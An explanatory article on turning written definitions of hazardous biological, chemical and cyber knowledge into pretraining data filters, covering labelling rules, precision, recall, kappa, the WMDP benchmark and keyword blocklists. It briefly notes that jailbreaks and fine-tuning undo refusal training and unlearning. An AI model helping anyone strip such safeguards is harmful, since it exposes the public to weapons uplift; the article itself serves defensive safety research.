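# Turning a Written Definition of Hazardous Knowledge into a Working Data Filter

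## What a hazard filter is and how its quality is measured

A hazard filter is a procedure for keeping dangerous knowledge out of an AI model, mostly knowledge that could help someone build a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, or break into computer systems. Before training a language model, the developer scores each piece of text it has gathered for how likely it is to be hazardous and deletes whatever scores too high. What the filter should remove is set out in a hazard definition, a statement in ordinary prose of which knowledge the model should not have. Nobody can apply this definition by hand to hundreds of millions of web pages, so developers approximate it with keyword lists, trained classifiers, and language models that grade text against written criteria.

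### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as a process that adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. A language model is trained to predict the next token, a short string of characters that is often a word or part of one. Given the words "the patient developed a high", a half-trained network might assign similar probabilities to dozens of continuations. If the real text continues with "fever", the training algorithm changes the weights slightly so that "fever" gets a higher probability next time. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, repeats this process over billions of tokens. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training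 it further on smaller, selected sets of text.

Next-token prediction works the same way on safe and dangerous subjects. If the training corpus (the whole collection of text) contains many papers on how a virus passes between animals, weights that encode some of the findings will predict those papers better, so training tends to move the weights toward encoding them.

The corpus is made up of documents, such as web pages, scientific papers and files of computer code. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used 409,935,485 documents in its main pretraining stage. They contained about 500 billion tokens, or about 1,200 per document. A person reading one document a minute without a break would need almost 780 years to read them all.

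Most filters delete whole documents, but a model can also learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents. A document-level filter can remove such a phrase only by deleting the whole document. The alternative is to score and remove individual tokens.

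### Why remove knowledge before training

Developers can also act later. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models (2026)* distinguishes safety classifiers, which guard access to a finished model, from methods that remove a capability after pretraining and methods that prevent it from developing. The most familiar safeguard, refusal training, teaches a model to decline dangerous requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in the model. Users get around it with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make the refusal fail, or by fine-tuning the model to stop refusing.

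Unlearning goes further and alters the weights after pretraining so that the model performs badly on a chosen subject. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proposed one such method in *The WMDP Benchmark*, but when they fine-tuned a treated model on hacking-related text, the lost performance returned. Rathi and Radford conclude more generally that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a pretrained model has it. This matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The developer cannot recall the copies or monitor their use, and any user with modest computing power can fine-tune them. The hope behind filtering, described in *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's plain-language post about the O'Brien study, is that even a fully jailbroken model is of little help on a subject it never learned.

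In 2024 Li and colleagues were doubtful about filtering because an adversary could restore the missing information by fine-tuning. Opinion has since shifted, and Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, treat it as established that fine-tuning quickly undoes unlearning and that filtering lasts substantially longer. But someone with enough hazardous text and computing power can still teach the subject to a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models could use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it might if the model had a search tool.

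A more basic objection is that much hazardous knowledge is dual-use. Vaccine researchers or network defenders may need it too, and a filter takes it away from every user. *Mark, Don't Erase (2026)* therefore proposes leaving hazardous sentences in the corpus and putting a special marker in front of each. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, had already noted a problem with an older technique of this type, which puts quality markers in front of training text. The model still learns the harmful knowledge, and a jailbreak might bring it out.

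Filtering mistakes are also expensive to fix, because a developer who finds after training that the filter removed the wrong text can fully repair the damage only by training again. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models far smaller than the leading ones under a computing contract worth $476,000. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It is therefore worth checking before training how well a filter matches its definition.

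### From the written definition to the trained model

Between the definition and the finished model lies a chain of steps:

hazard definition → decision rules → labels → scoring tool → threshold → removed text → trained model

Suppose the definition covers knowledge that gives uplift towards a biological weapon. Uplift is the amount by which a text or a model raises a person's ability to cause harm, beyond what that person could do without it. Labellers can't tell how much uplift a review article on influenza gives just by reading it. They need decision rules, which are detailed instructions on which texts fall under the definition. These might cover whether a laboratory method counts if it leaves out the quantities, or whether the history of a weapons programme counts at all. Labellers will use their own judgement wherever the rules are unclear. Web pages need such rules because they don't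 come labelled as dangerous or safe. Some fields avoid this problem because their data is already labelled in a useful way. For example, a genome generally comes with the name of its species, which helps when filtering by type of organism. Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, was built without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and their relatives).

People or language models then apply the rules to a sample of texts and label each one hazardous or harmless. They misread some, and the sample may lack whole kinds of text that the corpus contains. The developer uses the labels to build a scoring tool, which picks up whatever features separate the two groups, and these may be differences in vocabulary that have little to do with the labeller's reasons. The definition does not set the threshold, which is the score above which the filter removes a text. Developers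 choose it by weighing the hazardous texts the filter would miss against the useful texts it would remove, or by how much data they can spare.

Even if a filter classified every document correctly, its effect on the trained model would still be uncertain. Glarou and Jaggi point out that filtering rules only estimate which data teach the unwanted subject, and are a proxy for what the model learns from the remaining text.

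Li and colleagues followed most of the steps of building a hazard filter when they collected text about offensive hacking for their unlearning experiments, although they were gathering such text rather than removing it from a corpus. They searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for a list of keywords, then had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 and kept only those rated 9 or higher. They instructed the model to count a passage if it contained enough procedural detail for a reader to carry out an attack, and not to count a textbook or other resource on the subject that lacked that detail. This rule was about danger, but the keyword search before it selected text by topic, so the model never rated dangerous passages that contained none of the keywords. The wording of the rule also gives no reason to exclude a passage rated 8.

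Research on filters has concentrated on the later steps. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that drawing a precise boundary around unacceptable behaviour usually leaves grey areas that people can exploit, but they set this problem aside and targeted performance on an existing test.

### Counting a filter's errors

In this invented example, a corpus of one million documents contains 1,000 that meet the hazard definition. A filter flags 5,000 documents for removal, with the following result.

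| | Filter removes | Filter keeps | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hazardous | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 4,100 | 994,900 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all documents that meet the definition: 1,000 in a million, or 0.1%. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that really are hazardous, here 900 of 5,000, or 18%. Low recall leaves dangerous text in the corpus, and low precision costs the model harmless text. Researchers often combine the two in a single figure, the F1 score:

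F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This filter has an F1 of 0.30. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A filter that deleted the entire corpus would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 0.1%. The simple average of the two would be about 0.5, but F1 would be 0.002.

Accuracy, the share of all documents that the filter treats correctly, is the more intuitive measure, but it can be misleading when hazardous text is rare because nearly all the documents counted are harmless. The filter in the table handles 995,800 documents correctly, which makes it 99.58% accurate. A filter that removed nothing would be useless, yet it would score higher, at 99.9%.

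Prevalence distorts precision and F1 too, in a way that is easier to miss. The filter in the table wrongly flags about 0.4% of harmless documents. Suppose the developer tests it on 1,000 hazardous and 1,000 harmless documents, and it makes errors at the same rates. It will flag 900 of the hazardous documents and about four of the harmless ones. Precision is now above 99% and F1 about 0.95, although the filter has not changed. In general, with prevalence p, recall r and a share f of harmless documents wrongly flagged,

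precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

so precision falls as hazardous text gets rarer. Test sets tend to be much richer in hazardous text than any real corpus. In the one that O'Brien and colleagues built for their filters, 10,809 of 30,330 documents, or 36%, carried the hazardous label, and nobody would expect a third of the web to concern biological threats. There is a complication in the other direction. The harmless documents in a test set are often near-boundary text, which shares its topic and vocabulary with hazardous text and is harder to tell apart from it than a recipe or a football report. The value of f in the test may then be higher than in the corpus. A test-set F1 says little about the corpus unless the developer knows both prevalences and what kinds of harmless text each contains.

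F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, which a developer may not want. Rathi and Radford set their threshold where F1 was highest, as a fair balance between the two. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much harmless text in order to miss less hazardous text. The unit of counting also affects the scores, because counting documents gives a forum post the same weight as a textbook, while counting tokens weights each by its length.

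All of these measures depend on the labels, which in practice decide which documents go in the "hazardous" row of the table. A high F1 therefore shows that the filter agrees with the labels. If the labellers had marked every virology paper and nothing else as hazardous, a filter that deleted exactly those papers would have a perfect score, even if the written definition covered only weapons.

### WMDP, the common test

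To find out whether a filter changed the model, researchers need questions that only a model with the unwanted knowledge can answer. Publishing hazardous questions would spread the hazard, so Li and colleagues' Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) tests proxy knowledge, which is close to the hazardous kind and stands in for it but is less dangerous. WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Each has four answer options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

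The questions test three kinds of proxy for hazardous knowledge. Some test a precursor, such as published research on making known pathogens more transmissible, which comes before the design of new ones. Some test a neighbour, meaning a topic close to the sensitive part of a subject, and others test a component, such as one working part of a cyberweapon. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team cut any that an expert considered sensitive.

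Li and colleagues take a low score to mean that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine facts into a working plan. Models can also get some questions right by guessing from the answer choices. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, and that three language models shown only the answer choices all answered the same 405 biology questions correctly. The team dropped those questions and kept the other 868 as a more robust version of the test.

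WMDP comes with two collections of biology papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. The "forget" set holds 24,453 papers, including those the experts used to write the biology questions. The "retain" set holds 66,360 papers on general biology. Li and colleagues left the forget papers out of this set and used keywords to exclude the topics of the questions. The names come from unlearning, which tries to make a model forget one body of text and retain another. WMDP has similar sets for cybersecurity, with passages from GitHub, but Li and colleagues describe none for chemistry, where they were unsure that the benefits of unlearning would outweigh the loss of general ability.

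Filter builders have since used the biology papers as seed documents, the labelled examples from which a classifier learns. The label "hazardous" then means roughly "on the topics of the WMDP questions". The questions and the seed documents share a source, so a filter can do well on both without anyone having checked it against a hazard definition.

### Three studies of filtered models

Much of the public evidence on filters for hazardous knowledge comes from three experiments. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on an unfiltered corpus and some on filtered versions of it. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens in the main stage and 50 billion in a final stage richer in scientific text and worked questions. They tried to remove the biology knowledge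 that WMDP tests by filtering with a keyword list, either alone or followed by a classifier.

Chen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, targeted knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They scored every document in the corpus with a classifier and removed those above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples for each. They used WMDP questions to measure the harmful knowledge, and tests of science, mathematics, code and prose to measure what they wanted to keep.

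Rathi and Radford lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of the closely related field of biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. For some models they deleted whole medical documents, and for others only the medical tokens.

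## From a prose definition to rules a labeller can apply

AI companies publish their hazard definitions mainly as capability thresholds, which describe the capabilities at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The companies did not write these thresholds for sorting web pages, but they are still the closest thing to an official statement of what a filter should remove, and Chen and colleagues give Anthropic's policy as a reason for building their filter. The thresholds are hard for a labeller to apply because they describe people using a model, and the labeller has only a text.

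### The published thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (for example, an undergraduate STEM degree) to make or obtain, and then deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, which concerns new weapons, if it can stand in for the experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle, so that a well-resourced team could take a weapon from design to dissemination without recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists.

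OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has two levels. A model is "High" if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" (that is, uplift) in creating known biological or chemical threats. It is "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a dangerous biological agent by running laboratory equipment without human involvement.

| Threshold | Who gets help | With what | Compared with |
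|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, existing weapons | People with a basic technical background | Making or obtaining, and deploying, a weapon | No baseline given |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | The whole project, from design to dissemination | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant background | Creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
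| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Creating a new threat, or automated production | Resources of about 2021, a general rule for the category |

Words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" leave a lot to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. OpenAI and Anthropic define the scale of harm more precisely. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars, and Anthropic refers to new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Instructions for poisoning one person meet neither definition, though a developer might well want to remove them from the corpus too.

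The definitions also change. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for new weapons to better match the threat it was worried about. In March 2025 it had added a threshold covering moderately resourced state weapons programmes, but the current wording covers well-resourced teams. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was replacing a framework that mostly dates from December 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), released in November, still has sections on High and Critical biological capabilities. Labels that were right under one version may be wrong under the next, so a developer needs to record which version its labellers used.

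### From what a person can do to what a text contains

Uplift, the quantity behind all four thresholds, is a difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(person succeeds with the model) − P(person succeeds without it)

To decide whether a particular document should go, a developer would ideally want to know how much the document adds to that difference:

contribution of a document = uplift from a model trained on the whole corpus − uplift from a model trained on the corpus without that document

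Nobody can directly measure how much deleting a single document reduces uplift. That would require training a separate model without each document, or about 410 million models for the corpus that O'Brien and colleagues used, and then running trials in which people tried to build weapons with help from each one. The effect would also be close to zero for almost every document, because other documents repeat the same facts. Deleting a thousand papers together might reduce uplift a great deal even if deleting any one of them made no difference.

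Chen and colleagues suggest that future work could use influence functions, which estimate, without retraining, how a trained model would change if one training example had been missing. A developer could use them to find the documents that most raise a model's score on a test of harmful capabilities. This would remove the need for labellers, but the filter would match the written definition only as well as the test represented it.

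Labellers instead have to judge hazard from the words on the page, and three things that determine uplift are not there.

The first is the skill of the person getting help. A methods paper written for virologists may be useless to someone with a general science degree and save a team of specialists months of work. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organisation, distinguishes the danger of helping novices (novice uplift) from that of helping experts (expert enhancement). A labeller who pictures a novice will pass papers that one picturing an expert would flag. Difficulty alone is a poor reason to pass a text, though, because the person getting help reads the model's answers and may never see the original paper. A model that has learned from the paper may be able to explain it in simple terms.

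A labeller also can't tell what that person intends. Safeguards on a finished model can take some account of intent, and Anthropic plans to exempt trusted users from some of the classifiers that guard its models. Deleting text from the corpus allows no such exemptions. A labeller can sometimes work out why the author wrote a text, but an author who meant to warn people can still supply the detail an attacker needs.

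The last is what else the person can find or obtain. OpenAI measures uplift against unlimited access to the tools of 2021, when people already had search engines and online journals. Read strictly, this baseline would exempt almost every web page published by then, since a novice could have found the page without AI. Yet a model trained on those same pages might give substantial uplift by finding the relevant parts, connecting them and answering questions. Physical resources also matter. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a remaining barrier, though not an absolute one. A labeller can't tell from the wording of a protocol whether a future user will have a laboratory.

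For cybersecurity, it is even harder to work out from a capability threshold which texts to flag. OpenAI defines its High level partly by whether a model can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model may learn much of that skill from ordinary code and technical documentation, which no labeller would have reason to flag.

### What the rules have to settle

Decision rules replace these unknowns with features that a labeller can check. Someone has to choose the features, and each choice moves the boundary.

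The unit comes first. If the filter judges whole documents, as most do, the rules must settle how much hazardous content a document needs before it counts. If one passage is enough, long documents are at a disadvantage. Suppose labellers wrongly flag one harmless passage in every thousand, and their errors are independent. The chance that a harmless document with n passages gets flagged is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

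which is about 0.5% for an article of five passages and 39% for a book of 500. Measuring the density of hazardous content reverses the problem. One of the tools that Chen and colleagues tested scored each document by how densely it mentioned names from a list, and by that measure a single dangerous page in a long book hardly registers.

Labelling passages separately avoids both problems, but a passage may make little sense alone. A paragraph of instructions might refer to "the strain described above" when the strain is named two pages earlier. Rules for labelling passages therefore need to state how much surrounding text the labeller should read. Rules for labelling tokens need to state this too, since a single word is almost never hazardous by itself.

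The rules must also say how specific a text has to be to count as hazardous. Requiring procedural detail, as Li and colleagues did for hacking text, suits thresholds about novices and known weapons, because novices lack instructions. It suits thresholds about experts and new weapons less well, because a specialist can usually work out the procedure and may gain more from an idea without instructions, such as a suggestion about which property of a pathogen to study.

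O'Brien and colleagues avoided having to judge uplift by defining their target through the six topics of the WMDP biology questions, which include dual-use virology, viral vector research, and bioweapons and bioterrorism. A labeller can recognise a topic much more easily than a degree of uplift. The drawback is a wider boundary, since those questions test only a proxy for hazardous knowledge.

Public availability needs a separate rule because a strict comparison with what was public in 2021 would exempt almost everything. A developer could either ignore availability or exempt material that appears in standard textbooks, on the grounds that a model will learn such facts from many sources anyway and that removing all of them would damage its general knowledge of biology. The textbook exemption requires labellers with enough training in the subject to know what the textbooks contain.

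Harmless pieces of knowledge that become dangerous in combination are harder to deal with. Anthropic breaks the development of a new weapon into steps that include design, testing, formulation and dissemination. A document about one step may be ordinary pharmaceutical science, so rules that flag anything contributing to any step will take in large parts of medicine and engineering. Flagging only documents that cover several steps will miss knowledge spread over many papers, and a labeller reading one document can't know what the rest of the corpus contains. A middle course is to flag only text about the steps where experts judge knowledge to be scarcest. If a project needs every step, a model that can't help with one of them is of limited use to the project. This fails if the model can work out the missing step from the remaining data, or if the user already knows it.

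History, journalism, policy writing and defensive research share a lot of vocabulary with hazardous text. The rules can exempt these genres, which is simple, but a history of a weapons programme may include technical detail that a labeller would flag anywhere else. Or the rules can apply the same test of content to every genre. A paper on how a virus escapes the immune system would then be judged by what it contains, even if its purpose is defensive. Chen and colleagues regard it as an open question how far a filter can separate harmful information from beneficial science.

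### Five documents and two readings

Suppose a developer adapts Anthropic's first threshold and tells its labellers to flag any text that would significantly help someone with a basic technical background make or obtain a biological weapon and deploy it. Two labellers could reasonably interpret this instruction differently. One might ask whether the text would teach such a person something they would need, while the other might ask whether it gives usable instructions for part of the task.

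| Document | Would it teach the person something needed? | Does it give usable instructions? |
|---|---|---|
| News report on an outbreak | Keep | Keep |
| Textbook chapter on a family of viruses | Remove | Keep |
| Review article on how a pathogen spreads | Remove | Keep |
| Laboratory methods paper | Keep | Remove |
| Policy memo on gaps in the control of materials | Remove | Keep |

The two labellers agree only about the news report, which gives case numbers, symptoms and the government's response. The first labeller flags the textbook chapter because it explains the basic biology that someone outside the field would have to learn first, even though it has no instructions. The first labeller also flags the review article, which brings together findings from dozens of papers without describing how to repeat any experiment. The methods paper sets out a procedure in full, but in language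 that the first labeller thinks a person with a basic background could not follow. The policy memo has no laboratory content, but the definition covers obtaining a weapon as well as making one, and the memo's account of where controls are weak could help someone obtain one.

Neither reading is a stricter version of the other, so the developer can't reconcile them by moving a threshold. The first reading would also do a lot of damage if a filter applied it to every textbook. Chen and colleagues found that filtering too aggressively did the most harm in ordinary chemistry and biology. The second reading keeps the review article, which may be the most useful of the five documents to an expert. Its treatment of the methods paper seems better justified, because a model might be able to explain the paper to a novice.

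Labellers could settle most of these cases with a rule to flag any passage that gives instructions for an activity on an agreed list, in enough detail for a trained laboratory worker to attempt it. The rule would also cover instructions written for a harmless organism if they would work on a dangerous relative. Labellers would disregard the genre of the text and how easily someone could find the instructions elsewhere.

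This rule removes the methods paper if its procedure is on the list. It keeps the textbook chapter, the review and the news report, and it keeps the memo unless the list includes ways of acquiring materials. Labellers no longer have to think about weapons, catastrophes or uplift, because the experts who drew up the list have already done so. Those experts may be wrong, but others can inspect and dispute their list, which they could not do with thousands of separate guesses by labellers. "Enough detail" is still vague, and the usual remedy is to add examples of text that has enough detail and text that doesn't.

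Written rules may need such examples for language models too. Chen and colleagues asked a large model to flag text that broke a written set of rules about weapons content, which they called a "constitution". This method did better on test documents than any of their other tools. But when they used it as a second check on documents flagged by a classifier trained on labelled examples, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that real web pages may differ from the test documents, which a language model had written, or that the definition of harm may be too subtle to convey in a simple prompt.

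### Measuring agreement between labellers

A developer can find out how clear its rules are by having two people label the same documents independently. The obvious measure is the share of documents on which they agree, but when hazardous text is rare it misleads for the same reason that accuracy does. In this invented example, labellers A and B each flag 2% of 1,000 documents:

| | B flags | B passes | Total |
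|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A flags | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| A passes | 15 | 965 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

They agree on 970 documents, or 97%. Yet at least one of them flagged 35 documents, and they agreed on only five of those.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is what the labellers would reach if each flagged documents at random, at the same rate as before. Both would flag a document with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and both would pass it with probability 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604. Chance agreement is therefore 96.08%, and

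kappa = (0.97 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) ≈ 0.23

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These two labellers are much closer to chance than you would expect from the 97% figure.

Kappa depends on the mix of documents, as precision does. If A and B each flagged half of a sample and still agreed on 97% of it, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.94. A developer who tests its rules on a sample rich in hazardous text can't assume the same kappa for the corpus. But a sample of mostly recipes and football reports will contain too few difficult documents to show where the rules are unclear. It helps to report the whole table along with kappa, and to give separate results for text near the boundary.

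The table also helps show how the labellers disagree. Suppose A flags 10 documents in 1,000, and B flags the same 10 and 30 more. They again agree on 97%, but kappa is now 0.39. Here the labellers seem to rank documents similarly but draw the line in different places, so a clearer rule about the line may be enough. If each flags many documents that the other passes, as in the first example, they may be reading the definition differently. Either kind of disagreement can affect how many documents the filter removes. In a corpus of 410 million documents, A's line would remove about 4 million and B's about 16 million.

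Some developers may prefer to have labellers grade texts on several levels, so that they can decide later which levels to remove. Agreement between labellers can then be measured with a weighted form of kappa, which treats a disagreement of one level as less serious than a disagreement of three. But a single scale works only if texts have one order of danger, and the published thresholds give reason to doubt that they do. A review article may rank as more dangerous than a methods paper when the reader is an expert, but less dangerous when the reader is a novice. Separate grades for each kind of user would keep that information but would mean more work for the labellers.

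Labellers can agree closely and still apply the wrong labels, because the rules may depart from the definition. Checking for this requires someone who understands the definition and did not write the rules.

Published work on filters offers little guidance on writing rules for labellers. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test their classifiers with, so they had a language model write some. They counted its answers to WMDP questions as harmful and its answers to ordinary science questions as harmless, so no labeller had to apply a definition to a difficult text. They also read samples of the real text that their filter had flagged and found that these matched what they meant to remove. However, they do not report how many samples they read or any measure of agreement between readers, and reading only flagged text could not have revealed the hazardous documents that the filter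 missed.

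## Keyword lists: how they are built and what they catch

The simplest tool for scoring documents is a blocklist, a list of terms whose presence in a document flags it for removal or further review. A program counts the matches in each document, so scoring doesn't require anyone to judge the document as a whole, though someone has to decide which terms indicate the hazard. A term can show what a document is about, but seldom whether it would help anyone do harm.

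### From 15,231 papers to 6,178 terms

O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, to choose their terms. They gave it each of 15,231 papers from the WMDP forget set and asked for specialised scientific terms, such as the names of organisms, compounds, diseases and laboratory methods. They told it to leave out everyday English and words that COVID-19 had made common, such as "pandemic". They asked for terms that would set the paper's subject apart from other scientific fields, and did not mention danger.

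The second step was the first to screen for danger. The same model looked at each term on its own and decided whether it related to any of several categories of biological risk. O'Brien and colleagues have not published these categories. A term was kept if it matched at least one of them.

The third step was a ratio test. The team compared how often each term appeared in the target papers and in papers on general biology, and kept it only if the target papers supplied at least 40% of its occurrences. They chose 40% by trying different values on a separate set of documents. The test is more lenient than it may sound. If a fraction a of target papers and a fraction b of general papers contain a term, then in the full WMDP collections

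target papers' share = 24,453a / (24,453a + 66,360b)

A term equally common in both collections has a share of 27%. The share reaches 40% when the term is about 1.8 times as common in the target papers.

These steps left 6,178 terms. The filter flags a document that contains two or more of them. (One sentence in the paper implies more than two, but the descriptions of the method give two or more.)

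O'Brien and colleagues published a random sample of 100 terms. Some name groups of viruses or tools for engineering them. Many others are ordinary laboratory and medical terms, including "bioinformatics", "memory b cells", "microcephaly", a standard liquid for growing cells and a commercial kit for extracting DNA. A student's report on a routine experiment could easily contain two of these. Other entries will almost never match anything, such as a misspelled name of an immune disorder and what appears to be the database number of a single genetic sequence.

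### What the test results measure

O'Brien and colleagues tested the list on WMDP papers they had not used to build it, and on versions of those papers that a language model had rewritten as articles, lectures and exams. They then added some web documents labelled by Llama 3.3 and repeated the test.

| Test set | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WMDP papers and rewritten versions | 98.0% | 58.3% | 0.73 |
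| The same, with web documents added | 98.2% | 44.0% | 0.61 |

The 98% recall shows that the list catches research papers on the WMDP topics and other text that uses the same vocabulary. The test can't reveal hazardous web pages that the list misses, because the team drew its web documents from those the blocklist had already flagged. The published figures imply that the list flagged essentially all 7,664 of them again. The rewritten papers are not a hard test either, because the instructions for turning papers into articles and lectures required the model to keep all the technical terminology.

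The web documents are more informative about precision. Llama 3.3 labelled about 75,000 flagged web documents for training and testing the second stage of the filter. It put only 8,538 of them, or 11%, in the target category, even though its instructions were to include borderline cases. If that sample is typical and the labels are right, about eight in nine web pages that the list flags are off target. The target category was the WMDP topics, so precision would be lower against a narrower definition of hazard.

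In the main pretraining corpus, the list flagged 8.42% of documents, or about 34.5 million. This figure alone puts a ceiling on precision, because a filter can't correctly flag more hazardous documents than exist:

precision ≤ prevalence / share of documents flagged

Suppose 0.1% of documents met the hazard definition. Even if the list caught every one, its precision would be only 0.1 / 8.42, or 1.2%, and it would have flagged about 34 million harmless documents. Nearly 4% of documents would have to be hazardous for precision in the corpus to match the 44% in the test. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters probably have high false-positive rates. They did not measure the rates on the corpus because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult.

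### The C4 blocklist

An older and cruder list shows whom a word-matching filter can disadvantage. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) is a collection of English web pages from April 2019 that developers have used to train several well-known language models. To remove offensive language, its creators dropped every page that contained any word from a public list of "bad" words, which was originally made to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

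In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) recreated the corpus without this step and examined what the list had removed. They sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law or politics. Some of the remaining 69% were removed as intended, since the list was also meant to catch hateful and obscene text, but it was plainly not meant to catch pages on health or legislation.

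The removals also affected some groups more than others. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate which dialect of English each page was written in. The blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. The dialect model had learned from the vocabulary of tweets, so some of the gap may arise because it associates certain blocklisted words with certain dialects. Of the identities the team checked, the list was most likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation. In a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

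Dodge and colleagues advise against using blocklists on web text. A later paper, *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), identifies adult pages by their web addresses instead, using a list of about 3.7 million entries.

The O'Brien list has two protections that the C4 list lacked. It requires two matches, and its builders tested each term against harmless documents. But those documents were biology papers, so the ratio test couldn't detect terms that are common in other kinds of harmless writing. For example, the published sample includes an HIV drug. A page of advice for people with HIV might name that drug and one other listed term, and the filter would flag it.

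### Why word matching fails

Many words have more than one meaning. "Vector" can mean a virus that carries genes into a cell, an insect that spreads disease, or a quantity in mathematics. Requiring two matches reduces the number of pages flagged by accident. If 1% of harmless pages contained one listed term by accident and 1% contained another, only 0.01% would contain both, provided the accidents were independent. They are not independent in near-boundary text, where a page that mentions one laboratory enzyme is likely to mention another, so the two-term rule does little to keep such pages from being wrongly flagged.

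Documents that quote or name a hazard cause a similar problem. A news report may quote a threat, and a regulation has to name the pathogens it controls. A keyword list matches these terms just as it would in a set of instructions.

Keyword lists also miss hazardous text that is paraphrased. An author can describe a technique without its technical name, or use a nickname for a pathogen. O'Brien and colleagues made this problem worse by asking for terms that would be rare or absent outside scientific literature. Such a list is most likely to miss instructions in plain language, which may also help a novice most. English terms will also miss much of the text in other languages. Exact matching can fail even when only the spelling differs. The published sample has the British spelling "in situ hybridisation", which would not match the American spelling unless the full list contains both.

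Researchers name new strains, tools and methods every year, and a keyword list drawn from older papers can't contain those names. The maintainers of the web-address list behind the 2022 corpus update it two or three times a week. A developer could refresh a hazard list before each training run, but that wouldn't change models already trained on data filtered with the old list.

Long documents have more chances to match a keyword. In C4, the blocklist reduced the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion, removing 7.6% of the documents but 21% of the text. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens each, and the remaining ones about 430.

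Requiring more matches does not solve this. Suppose harmless text contains a listed term once in every 10,000 words on average, scattered at random. About one 500-word page in 800 will contain two or more matches, but virtually every 100,000-word book will.

Chen and colleagues tested a density score based on a list of names connected with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The score corrects for length but can miss a dangerous page in a long book.

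Chen and colleagues meant their list to catch only some kinds of harmful text, so they left it out when they compared their tools on test documents. They did try it in a full filter, which flagged a document if either the list or a trained classifier flagged it. Adding the list did not consistently improve on the classifier alone. They suggest that the classifier may already have caught most of the text that contained the listed names.

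### Filtering by species

The species names attached to genetic and protein sequences avoid many of these problems. Each name has one meaning, nobody can paraphrase it, and a developer can use it to remove all sequences from a whole branch of the tree of life without interpreting any text.

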